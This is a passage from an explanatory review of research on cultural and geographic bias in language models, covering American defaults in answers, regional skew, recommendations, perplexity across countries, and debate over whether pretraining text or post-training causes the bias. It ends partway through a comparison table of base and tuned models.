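|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the American answer appears beside the local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for "my" phone code, a model lists those of Korea, the United States and Japan |
| Selection: the model prefers a local answer that is also the American one | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it gives 911, which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain |
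| Erasure: the American answer replaces the local one | 6.5% | Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, it gives the date of the American one |
| Framing: the model uses the United States only as a comparison | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, it adds the figure for English |

The average of 0.24 overstates how often users get a wrong answer. The 26% baseline assumes one answer per response, so a model that lists several countries has several chances to include the American answer. Erasure is the clearest failure, at 6.5%. Intrusion may only make a response longer, though which foreign country a model adds still matters. Mor-Lan and colleagues calculate the excess only for the United States. The same figure for Japan or China would show whether models favour the United States in particular or mention any large country.

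The number of answers also accounts for much of the difference in US bias between base and tuned models. In a comparison that gave both the same three neutral examples to follow, tuning raised US bias in every model family. Tuned models also listed more answers per question, and the increase in answers correlated with the increase in US bias (r = 0.95). Larger models had more US bias, with or without tuning.

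Naming the country does not completely remove the problem. When prompts began with a label such as "Locale: Mexico", American answers made up a larger share of the mistakes in more accurate models. Wrongly American answers can still become less common overall, because these models make fewer mistakes. If a model is wrong 25% of the time and a fifth of its errors are American, 5% of its answers are wrongly American. If a better model is wrong 5% of the time and two-fifths of its errors are American, the figure is 2%.

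### How the verdict depends on the standard

LocQA also shows which countries do well among those that share a language. Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States had more than their expected share of the answers in Spanish, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador had less. In French, France did well and Haiti, Congo and Mali did badly. In English, the United States was ahead of Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. The measure is a ratio:

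regional bias = a country's share of the model's matching answers ÷ its share of the correct answers in LocQA

Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that models favour populous countries and "erase" smaller ones. But their expected shares give each country roughly the same weight, whatever its population. They found that a country's ratio rises by about 0.19 when its number of speakers is ten times larger. Suppose that two countries have 100 million and 10 million speakers of the same language, and that their ratios are 1.10 and 0.91. The model then gives the large country's answer about 1.2 times as often as the small country's. Whether this is too often or too seldom depends on the standard:

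| Standard | Answers due to the large country for each one due to the small country | Verdict on a ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every country counts equally | 1 | Slightly favours the large country |
| Every speaker counts equally | 10 | Strongly favours the small country |
| The single answer most likely to suit the user | All of them | Favours the small country even more |

If people in both countries use chatbots equally, a user who gives no location is about ten times as likely to live in the large one, which explains the last row. A model that can give only one answer is therefore right most often when it always gives the large country's answer. Everyone in the small country would then get the wrong answer, which is a good reason for a model to ask where the user lives.

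The figure of 1.2 probably understates the models' preference for large countries, because an answer shared by several countries, such as "peso", counts for each of them and makes their shares more similar. Population explains only 41% of the variation between countries.

### Omission and simplification

In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), Qadri, Davani and colleagues at Google call it omission when a country is missing from a model's answers, and simplification when a country appears often but is always portrayed the same way. They tested each with one of Google's older models.

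Researchers tested for omission by telling PaLM 2 about an interest, such as art, museums or a spiritual journey, and asking which city to visit. None of its 280 answers included a city in Western, Central or Eastern Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean or three regions of the Pacific. Southern Europe appeared in 49% of answers, Western Europe and Eastern Asia in 41% each, and North America in only 22%.

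Europe attracts many tourists, so visitor numbers could justify part of this imbalance, but they don't easily justify leaving out eight regions entirely. If a region deserved 1% of recommendations, 280 independent answers would omit it only about 6% of the time (0.99²⁸⁰ ≈ 0.06). But a model's answers are not independent, because it tends to repeat the same choice. London was the only city it named in Northern Europe, and Paris made up 94% of mentions of Western Europe. Some of the omissions therefore come from repetition, which affects cities in Europe, such as Stockholm, as well as cities elsewhere, such as Lagos.

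To study simplification, Qadri and colleagues collected 50 descriptions of each of 50 cities from PaLM, and crowdworkers marked the themes in each one. European and North American cities scored highest for culture. Nine of the ten cities with the lowest scores for culture were in Africa or Asia, as were seven of the ten with the highest scores for the economy. One description of Mogadishu gives its location and then turns to the civil war. The war may well belong there, but a reader who learns nothing else about the city has a poor picture of it. Counting mentions would miss this problem, because Mogadishu had as many descriptions as Paris.

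The language of the question may also affect how much detail a model gives about a place. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, asked seven models in 13 languages to write short scenes from daily life, such as a person from China having dinner. The models tended to show more cultural awareness in English. Cultural awareness here included naming specific dishes or books and choosing ones from the right country.

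### Guesses from a user's name

Many chatbots have access to a user's name, and some store it for later conversations. In *Presumed Cultural Identity* (2025), Pawar, Arora and colleagues tested whether a user's name changes the suggestions a chatbot gives. They asked questions in English about food, clothing and traditions, with and without an opening line such as "My name is Juan", using 900 popular first names from 30 countries. They tested four open models, and GPT-4o-mini with a smaller set of names. They used another model to classify whether each answer favoured a particular country's culture, and its labels matched those of human annotators 95% of the time.

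When prompts included no name, the models drew most often on Japan and India. A model that defaults to American law may therefore still suggest Japanese food or dress. Korean and Russian names produced some of the largest shifts towards their own countries. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect, or even made suggestions from those countries less common.

Names that several countries share show how models choose between them:

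| Name | How strongly answers favoured each country |
|---|---|
| Mark | United States 10.1%, United Kingdom 5.6%, Ireland 3.0%, Canada 1.0% |
| Juan | Mexico 13.9%, United States 11.3%, Spain 6.2%, Peru 3.0% |
| Mohammed | Morocco 6.9%, Egypt 5.0% |
| Jun | Japan 19.5%, China 10.1%, Philippines 2.8% |

Pawar and colleagues see this as stereotyping, since the models link a name used in several countries mostly to one or two of them. But the scores for Juan in Mexico, Spain and Peru are roughly in line with those countries' populations of about 130, 49 and 34 million. Population explains the other rows less well. Egypt has about three times as many people as Morocco but a lower score for Mohammed, and Canada has far more people than Ireland but a lower score for Mark. Even a guess exactly proportional to population could be wrong for a particular Juan, who may have grown up in Stockholm.

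### Films

Describing the user explicitly can have larger effects. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025), Andre, Dyer and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 12B a list of 500 highly rated films and asked it to pick the best 20 for a user. They counted films from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand as Western and averaged the results over five runs.

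| Description of the user | Western films among the 20 picks |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| American | 94.0% |
| Japanese | 22.0% |
| Chinese | 48.0% |
| Muslim | 85.3% |
| Buddhist | 93.3% |
| African | 96.0% |

The model's picks for a user with no description were almost the same as its picks for a Western user. Stating a nationality could change the picks a great deal, but stating a religion hardly changed them, even though most Buddhists live in Asia. A Muslim user may live in Jakarta or Detroit, so it isn't obvious how far a model should adjust for religion alone.

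These figures are hard to judge because Andre and colleagues do not report how many of the 500 films were Western. If 90% were, random picks would give a share of about 91.3%. If only 60% were, the model strongly favoured Western films. The 96% for an African user may only mean that the list had hardly any African films. The change from 91.3% to 22.0% is sounder evidence, because the model picked from the same list for both users. It shows that the model could pick many non-Western films when given a reason to.

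### Brands, universities and weekend trips

Work on brands began with the tone of models' descriptions. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) found that models associated global brands with many more positive words than local brands, according to *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* by Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026). Rienecker and colleagues studied recommendations. In March 2025 they asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 a total of 2,070 questions in English, covering ten topics and nine types of consumer, such as people who are on a budget or care about the environment.

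They took the first five recommendations from each answer and sorted brands by the location of their headquarters, so a Nike shoe from a Vietnamese factory counted as American. For each type of consumer they then compared regions with a log ratio:

log ratio = ln((American recommendations + 0.5) ÷ (recommendations from the other region + 0.5))

The 0.5 avoids division by zero. Turning the average log ratios back into ordinary ratios gives the number of American recommendations for each one from the other region:

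| Topic and comparison | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars, United States to Asia | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Running shoes, United States to Europe | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Smartphones, United States to Asia | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Universities, United States to Europe | 11.7 | 8.6 | 13.2 |
| Weekend cities, United States to Europe | 47 | 5.5 | 0.4 |

DeepSeek usually favoured the United States less than the two American models did, but it still recommended American universities 13 times as often as European ones. All three models recommended the same few brands whatever the type of consumer. They named Tesla in about 90% of answers about electric cars and Samsung in over 90% of those about smartphones.

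The paper also compares some of its results with outside data. The top ten in the 2025 QS university ranking contains four American, five European and one Asian institution. By that measure, a fair ratio of American to European universities would be 0.8, far below the ratios in the models' answers. Other rankings have more American universities at the top, but they would need about nine American universities for every European one to match GPT-4o's answers.

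The evidence on running shoes is weaker. Four of the ten best-selling brands are American, three are European and three are Asian, which suggests a fair ratio of about 1.3. But this count gives Nike the same weight as much smaller brands, so the fair ratio could be much higher if recommendations should follow sales. For electric cars, following sales would instead favour a Chinese company, BYD, which sells the most.

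For weekend trips, Rienecker and colleagues compared the models' suggestions with the ten cities that receive the most international visitors, eight of which are in Asia and two in Europe. Nine of GPT-4o's ten most frequent suggestions were American, as were all ten of Gemini's. International visits are a poor standard because people usually spend a weekend somewhere near home. Asheville, the small city in North Carolina that Gemini suggested most often, is a sensible choice for someone in Atlanta but useless to someone in Sweden, where the researchers were working. Gemini also recommended Verizon in 88% of its answers about telecommunications, though Verizon's mobile network covers only the United States. These answers are better evidence of an American default than the answers about shoes, because they would be useless to most of the world's people whatever the worldwide sales figures were.

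### How well models predict text from different countries

Most of the results so far come from models that had already gone through post-training. In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024), Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi studied two families of base models, OPT from Meta and BLOOM from an international project. They collected English tweets from the areas around 927 airports and measured how well the models predicted them. To keep the topics similar, they built each sample from one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "family" or "money".

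Their measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words. Dunn and colleagues rescaled the results so that 0 is the average of all samples and 1 is one standard deviation worse than average:

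| Country | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |

The models should be equally accurate for everyone who writes in English, and they clearly were not. Larger versions had much the same skew as smaller ones. Neither a country's population nor its income per person explained the skew, although income seems to matter a lot in Kerche and colleagues' rankings.

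Some of the gap may come from the tweets rather than from how well the models know a country's English. People in India and the Philippines often mix other languages into their English, and a language detector will not catch every mixed tweet. Local names also make a tweet harder to predict, and Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity cannot separate knowledge of a dialect from knowledge of places.

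Even so, the skew was present before any post-training, and it was similar in two model families, one trained only on English and the other on 46 languages. This fits with American and British text dominating both corpora, but Dunn and colleagues could not check this directly because neither corpus has a record of which countries its text came from.

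## The view that pretraining text causes cultural bias

The simplest explanation for the skew that Dunn and colleagues found in base models is that models learn from what people write, and people write far more about some countries than others. In *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's training text is likely to contain much more about Christmas than Diwali, and more about New York than Nairobi. They see this as a major reason models favour Western settings, even in other languages.

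This view holds that models contain little information about cultures that seldom appear in their training text, and that they default to the most common culture when a question doesn't name one. These claims need separate evidence, because a model could describe a Nigerian wedding perfectly on request and still describe an American one whenever the question didn't mention Nigeria.

### How counts become answers

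After each prediction in pretraining, the training program adjusts the model slightly to make the text that came next more likely. Every time "Japan" and "kimono" occur together, the link between them gets a little stronger. A rare pairing gets few of these adjustments, and training on other text can undo them before the pairing comes up again. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that models periodically forget facts during pretraining, so a fact has to recur often enough for the model to retain it.

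Suppose that a model has learned the proportions of its text accurately. One country has 40% of the mentions of weddings, and twenty others have 3% each. If a question gives no hint about the country, the model's probabilities will be 40% for the large country and 3% for each of the others. What it actually writes also depends on the temperature, T, the setting that Kerche and colleagues had turned down to 0.1:

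new probability of country i = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … + p₂₁^(1/T))

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, so the large country's share becomes 0.40² ÷ (0.40² + 20 × 0.03²) = 0.16 ÷ 0.178, or about 90%.

| Temperature | Large country | Each small country | All twenty small countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Close to 0 (always the likeliest answer) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

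A country that supplies less than half of the training text can therefore account for nearly all of a model's answers, so a model that gives American answers 90% of the time was not necessarily trained on text that is 90% American.

A strong enough hint in the question can overcome the large country's head start. Suppose the question contains a word that appears in 30% of the texts about one small country and in 1% of the texts about every other country. At a temperature of 1, the small country's probability rises from 3% to 48%, and the large country's falls to 21%. But if the word appears in only 3% of the small country's texts, the large country remains more likely, at 38% to the small country's 8%.

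The language of a question can influence which culture a model's answer reflects. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) tested this by asking models questions in several languages, translating all the answers into English and having another model guess the culture behind each one. The second model usually chose a culture associated with the language of the question. The researchers hypothesize that the strength of this link depends on how much text about a culture the answering model has seen in that language.

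### Tracing answers back to the corpus

Li and colleagues used OLMo-7B, a model whose developers published its training text, which let them check its answers against that text. They gave it unfinished sentences about people from 110 cultures, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and collected 300 completions per culture for food and 300 for clothing. Another model then listed the items in each completion, such as miso soup.

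Next, they looked for documents that could have taught the model to link an item with a culture. A document counted if it mentioned both within 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), the most that OLMo-7B can process at once, and mentioned that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. If it mentioned the culture only half as often as the others or slightly more, it still counted when the item and the culture were within two sentences of each other. Each pair then got a score:

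contribution score = documents linking the item to the culture ÷ all documents containing the item

Li and colleagues called an item "memorized" for a culture if that culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all the cultures for which the model had produced the item. If the model had produced the item for five or fewer cultures, they called it memorized for the culture with the highest score, provided that score was above 1/110.

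| Result | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Different items in the answers | 2,370 | 1,002 |
| Items memorized for some culture | 46% | 26% |
| Cultures with at least one memorized item | 97 of 110 | 45 of 110 |
| Rank correlation between a culture's memorized items and the documents mentioning it | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Share of answers made up of generic items | 79% | 91% |
| Share of answers made up of memorized items | 4.1% | 0.8% |

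A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations of 0.67 and 0.54 mean that the model tends to produce more of a culture's own dishes and clothes when more documents mention that culture, which supports the claim about knowledge.

The correlations come partly from the method, though. A culture with more documents has more chances to appear near any given item, which raises its contribution scores. The cutoff also prevents any item produced for six or seven cultures from counting as memorized, because with so few scores, none can be 2.6 standard deviations above the average. To check the method, Li and colleagues asked people born in eight of the countries which items were typical of their culture. Their judgements matched the method's fairly well for clothing (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and less well for food (0.67).

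The last two rows of the table matter more for defaults. Most answers named generic items such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts, which the model produced for at least half of the cultures. In the corpus, almost all of the generic clothes were at least a thousand times as frequent as the memorized ones. The frequency mechanism predicts this, but the resulting answers are more bland than American. Jeans are a reasonable guess for what a neighbour from almost anywhere wears, but they tell a reader nothing about Ghanaian clothing. Averages also hide large differences between cultures, since memorized items made up 42% of the food answers for Mexico and none for Trinidad.

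The model also named items from one culture in answers about another. For example, it associated kimonos with South Koreans, though it had memorized them as Japanese. The more documents on food or clothing a culture had, the more often its items appeared in answers about other cultures, with rank correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing. But the method sometimes classifies a correct answer as borrowed. It assigns biryani to India, so it counts the dish as borrowed in an answer about a Pakistani, although biryani is a staple in Pakistan too.

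Li and colleagues studied one fairly small model and got similar results for a later version of it, but they didn't test whether removing documents and retraining the model would change its answers. Other work suggests that the link between frequency and knowledge is more general. In *From Facts to Folklore* (2025), six models did better on popular Bengali terms than on obscure ones, whether or not the terms were given in context.

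*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that models often answered questions about China, India and Japan more accurately than questions about Germany or Spain, although they worked better in Western languages. GPT-4 answered nearly 80% of questions correctly for China and India, about the same share as for the United States. The questions about Germany may have been harder. But there is a lot of English text about India, so counting mentions of a country in any language, as Li and colleagues did, is probably a better guide to a model's knowledge of that country than counting text in the country's own language.

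### Online text and survey answers

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, did use languages, because OpenAI does not publish its training text. They asked GPT-4o 94 questions from the World Values Survey in each of 21 languages, telling it to answer as a citizen of a particular country. The Swahili questions, for example, asked for a Kenyan's answers. They averaged three answers to each question and counted an error if the result differed from the country's real average by at least half of that average:

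error if |model's answer − country's average| ÷ country's average ≥ 0.5

They then compared GPT-4o's error rate for each of the 21 languages with the logarithm of that language's share of websites, as measured by W3Techs. A linear fit explained 44% of the variance in error rates. The error rate for the languages with the least online text was more than five times that for the languages with the most.

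A correlation across countries between scarce text in a language and model error can't show that the scarcity causes the error, although it is often taken as evidence of this. Countries whose languages are rare online also differ from the others in wealth, religion and politics. A model that ignored the named country and always gave the answers of a secular, tolerant person would have a low error rate for Germany and a high one for Nigeria or Ethiopia, because people in those two countries hold different views. Hausa and Amharic are rare online and German is common, so the correlation would appear even if the model had learned nothing about values from any of these languages. The bias could still come from the large amount of English text in the corpus, but adding Hausa text might not fix it.

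The definition of an error may inflate the correlation, because it is much stricter for countries where people mostly reject something. On a scale from 1 to 10, an answer of 3 is an error if the country's average is 2, but if the average is 8, only an answer of 4 or lower is an error. Languages with little online text did especially badly on ethical norms, where many survey questions ask how justifiable a kind of behaviour is. Kazemi and colleagues tried other thresholds and found that the correlation was strongest at a threshold of about 60%, but every threshold was relative to the country's average, so this does not remove the problem.

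The choice of languages also affected the result. Kazemi and colleagues left out Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate for a language with a fair number of websites. Including it would probably have weakened the correlation. Removing English, Spanish and Portuguese also weakened the correlation. Kazemi and colleagues think these languages benefit from text written in many countries. However, all three are also near the top of the range, and removing points from one end often weakens a correlation.

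The same analysis explained 72% of the variance for the older GPT-4-turbo. The languages' shares of the web were the same in both analyses, so the difference must come from something OpenAI changed. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that new data and training methods were responsible. Between the two models, error rates for low-resource languages fell by about 10 percentage points relative to those for high-resource languages. So the amount of text online does not by itself determine how well a model represents a society.

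### Frequent words that models handle badly

If frequency were the whole story, models should do best with the most common words. Evidence from Arabic shows that they sometimes do not. It began with a 2024 study by Tarek Naous and colleagues, *Having Beer after Prayer?*, which introduced a test called CAMeL. They took sentences from Arabic posts on Twitter in which only an Arab item would make sense, such as one about visiting "the Arab city of" somewhere, and removed the item. They then compared the probabilities that models gave to Arab and Western names, dishes and places in the gap:

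Cultural Bias Score = pairs in which the Western item is more probable ÷ all pairs of one Arab and one Western item

The score should be close to 0% because the Western items do not fit, but the study found that models strongly favoured them. Plum and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the bias comes from the training text.

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, looked for the cause. They expanded the test to 58,086 items in both Arabic and English, and added a task in which a model has to pick out the item mentioned in a longer passage. The passages were the same for Arab and Western items. These are the results for Llama 3.3, a model from Meta:

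| Item | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | 99.1% | 97.7% |

The gap between Arab and Western places was 15 points in Arabic and about one point in English. The model recognised nearly all the Arab places in English, so a lack of information about these places can't explain the larger gap in Arabic.

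Naous and Xu then used mC4, a large public collection of web text, as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data and counted how often each Arab item appeared in it. As the frequency view predicts, models did badly on some items that appeared fewer than ten times. They did best on items that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. Accuracy dropped for items that appeared more than a million times, and much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

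Many of these very frequent items are ordinary Arabic words with other meanings. "Makloube", a rice dish, also means "flipped", and the name of one town also means "proposed". Among the most frequent Arab place names, the largest models recognised nearly 90% of those with one meaning but barely 70% of those with several. Western names rarely have this problem in Arabic because they are usually transliterations, like "lasagna", with no other meaning. Words from other languages that use the Arabic script add to the confusion. The Moroccan town of Ouazzane, for example, is spelled like the Persian word for "weight".

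The way models split text into tokens makes this worse. The software that builds a model's vocabulary merges letters that often occur together, so a very common word becomes a single token, while a rare one remains several pieces. When the word is a single token, the model gets the same token for the dish and the adjective. Accuracy was lowest for names of Arab places that were a single token, especially if the name had several meanings. The problem was most obvious in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic, with a vocabulary of about 93,000 Arabic tokens. Plum and colleagues reverse this result when they write that models did poorly on such words because they had not seen them in enough contexts and had broken them into fragments.

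These findings rule out the simple claim that more mentions mean better performance, but they are compatible with a subtler version of the frequency view. In this version, performance depends on how often each meaning of a word appears, which word counts don't measure. If "makloube" usually means "flipped", a model that settles on the most common meaning will often fail to recognize the dish. Adding more general Arabic text would add more uses of both meanings and might not help. Picking an item out of a passage is also a narrow skill, and a model that does it badly won't necessarily default to Western culture in open conversation.

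*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for nine Asian languages and six cultures. It tested four models: Llama 3.3, Google's Gemma 3, Aya Expanse from the Canadian company Cohere, and Qwen2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. In sentences where only an Asian item made sense, the share of pairs in which the models gave the Western item a higher probability was usually 30–40%. Random choice would give 50%, so the models favoured the right culture only weakly. This share was only slightly higher for sentences that suited any culture, so clear hints about the setting had little effect.

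The other tasks in Camellia don't show a general preference for the West. The models usually identified Asian items in passages more accurately than Western ones, although Llama and Qwen did the opposite in Vietnamese and Urdu. When judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, Llama and Gemma tended to link Western items with negative feelings. The Western advantage that Naous and Xu found in Arabic therefore doesn't carry over to every language.

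### Models from different countries

If pretraining text causes cultural bias, a model trained mostly on Chinese text should have different biases from one trained mostly on English. Camellia offers some support, since Qwen did best of the four models in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Naous and colleagues suggest that Alibaba had more relevant training text, but they could not check this because none of the four companies has published its training data. They looked for indirect evidence in the models' vocabularies, which developers build from frequent strings of text. Models with more tokens in a language's script tended to do better in that language.

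*The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that models are "statistical mirrors of their cultural corpora". In the study, GPT-4 and a Chinese model responded to 200 dilemmas, scenarios and unfinished sentences, including one about whether an employee should put a personal project ahead of helping the team. GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and −1.05 for acceptance of hierarchy, while the Chinese model scored −0.89 and 0.76.

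Their study doesn't support that conclusion, because they didn't examine either corpus. The two models also come from different companies and received different post-training. It is also unclear which Chinese model they tested. The paper reports results for Baidu's ERNIE Bot, but its description of the method mentions ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen only as examples.

Other comparisons don't show the same pattern. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models with survey answers from three countries, and no model was closest to the people of its own country. Luther and Brown had also found DeepSeek's models closer to Americans than to Chinese people. These results could still fit the corpus view, because Chinese developers may use a lot of English text.

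### Experiments that change the training text

The best way to test this view is to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text, but researchers need to know which culture each text comes from. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to label 30.9 billion web documents by region using clues in their addresses, but succeeded for only 25.6%. Even these labels are uncertain. In a sample of the highest-confidence labels, 41% matched the region declared in the page and 22% matched the server's location.

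News is easier to sort by origin because the publisher's country is usually known. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained small models from scratch on English-language news from Africa, America, Asia and Europe. Some models were trained on news from one continent and others on news from all four, but the total amount of text was always the same, about 42 billion tokens. The models trained on one continent always predicted its news better than news from elsewhere. Leaving one continent out of the mixture made predictions for its news worse, even when each article was labelled with its source.

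This is the strongest evidence for the claim about knowledge, because only the text changed. It also links the result to the corpus, which Dunn and colleagues' study of tweets did not do. However, a model could get better at predicting African news by learning the names of African politicians, without learning more about African customs.

Mukherjee and colleagues also argue that models have often learned the local fact but give the globally dominant one. They wrote 1,700 questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures, and asked each question for two countries. They counted a success when the model's preference moved towards the right answer for both. Their largest model, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), succeeded on 21% of the questions when trained on text without source labels and 24% when trained on text with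 them. Both versions were trained on the same articles, so the gain came from learning which facts belong to which place. The gain is small, though, and many of the remaining failures could be due to missing knowledge.

Adding cultural text late in pretraining also helps a little. In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a further 10 billion tokens, with or without extra cultural and regional material. The extra material raised its score from 62.3% to 63.5% on INCLUDE (a test of regional knowledge in many languages), from 60.1% to 61.2% on an Indonesian test, and from 60.1% to 64.0% on a Turkish one. Some of the material they prepared was multiple-choice questions written by another model. The tests are also multiple-choice, so part of the gain may come from practice with the format.

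None of these experiments measured which country's culture a model describes when the user doesn't specify a country. A direct test would be to train one model on text that is 40% American and another on text that is 10% American, then ask both to describe a wedding. If the second model described American weddings much less often, the claim that pretraining text affects a model's cultural defaults would have the same kind of support as the claim that it affects a model's knowledge.

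Experiments on stereotypes come closer to measuring a preference, and they suggest that the effects of changing the mix of training text are hard to predict. *IndoBias* (2026) trained models on different Indonesian texts and measured how often they preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. The score was 0.585 after training on unfiltered web pages, 0.555 after Wikipedia and 0.546 after news articles. All three sources were in Indonesian, so the kind of text mattered as well as the amount. Adding text in Javanese and Sundanese, two of Indonesia's regional languages, mostly increased the preference for stereotypes, so more diverse text does not automatically make a model less biased.

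Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed stereotypes through more than 780 saved stages of training. For each pair of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, they checked which pairing was more typical of the corpus. They used pointwise mutual information, which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict:

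PMI = log(probability of both words together ÷ (probability of the first × probability of the second))

The models' preferences were unrelated to these figures at the start of training but clearly linked to them after 2,000 steps. In one OLMo 2 model, most of the increase in stereotyping came within the first 7% of pretraining. This fits the idea that models absorb frequent pairings as part of learning to predict text.

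Changing the mixture had much less regular effects. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on two English corpora, Dolma and DCLM, in different proportions:

| Share of DCLM in the mixture | Stereotyped sentence preferred |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

If bias simply followed the proportions of the text, the score should change steadily from one end of the table to the other. Some of the irregularity may be chance, because when Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a smaller model that differed only in their random starting point, the same score had a standard deviation of 0.84 points, nearly as large as the difference in score between the two pure corpora. Both corpora are also general collections of English text, so swapping one for the other changes the data much less than replacing American text with Nigerian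 text would.

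## The view that post-training causes cultural bias

People mostly use assistants rather than base models, and the country a model assumes by default could change during post-training. Some researchers think much of the bias arises at this stage. In their view, pretraining gives a model information about many cultures, and post-training teaches it to draw mainly on a few of them. Their best evidence comes from asking models the same questions before and after post-training.

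### Questions that make a model choose a place

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) introduces Culture-Related Open Questions (CROQ), a set of 1,320 questions about culture that name no place, such as "What traditional dances exist?" The set covers 66 subjects, from mythology to wages, in 24 languages. Each prompt included instructions for the model to be brief and to choose a place itself. GPT-4o-mini then listed up to five places that each answer mentioned or implied. In a manual check of 264 answers, these lists were 98% accurate.

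Eight models answered the questions in every language. Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of the answers were about a country where the question's language is official, such as Greece for a question in Greek. The table counts mentions of Japan and the United States in the other answers.

| Model | Answers about a country where the language is official | Other mentions of Japan | Other mentions of the United States |
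|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command-R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

Five models mentioned Japan more often than the United States, two mentioned the United States more often, and Gemini mentioned both equally often. Japan had also come up often when Pawar and colleagues asked about food and clothing without giving a user's name.

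However, the counting method exaggerates Japan's lead. English counts as an official language of the United States in this study, so the last column excludes mentions of the United States in answers to English questions, while the column before it includes mentions of Japan in those answers. Without the questions in English and Japanese, Japan has 10,368 mentions and the United States 8,782, compared with 13,261 and 9,518 in the table, and each country leads in 11 of the other 22 languages. Japan is still a surprisingly strong default. Even in English, the eight models mentioned it 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times.

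The simplest version of the pretraining view doesn't easily explain how often the models mentioned Japan. Japanese made up 5.2% of the Common Crawl release that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues consulted, less than Russian or German. Yet the models mentioned Japan 577 times per language on average, compared with 92 times for Germany and 33 for Russia, again excluding each country's own language. As with India, though, there may be a lot of English text about the country, for example about Japanese food, theatre and manners. The rankings also varied by subject, with the United States first for geography and the economy, and Japan only third or fourth for politics and history.

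Another result from the study fits the pretraining view better. Models named more countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of 0.84. They named 157 countries on average in English and 41 in Assamese. But a question in Assamese almost certainly comes from someone with ties to India, so an Indian answer is sensible, whereas an English speaker could be almost anywhere. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect how much can be inferred about speakers from their language.

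### The same models before and after tuning

To find out when the preferences arise, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with their tuned versions, in English only. They measured how evenly the answers were spread with normalized entropy:

normalized entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) ÷ ln n

Here p₁ is the first country's share of all mentions, and n is the number of countries. If a model names four countries equally often, the result is 1. If one country has 97% of the mentions and three others have 1% each, it is about 0.12. Each cell gives the figure for the base model and then for the tuned one:

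| Model | Countries named | Normalized entropy | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
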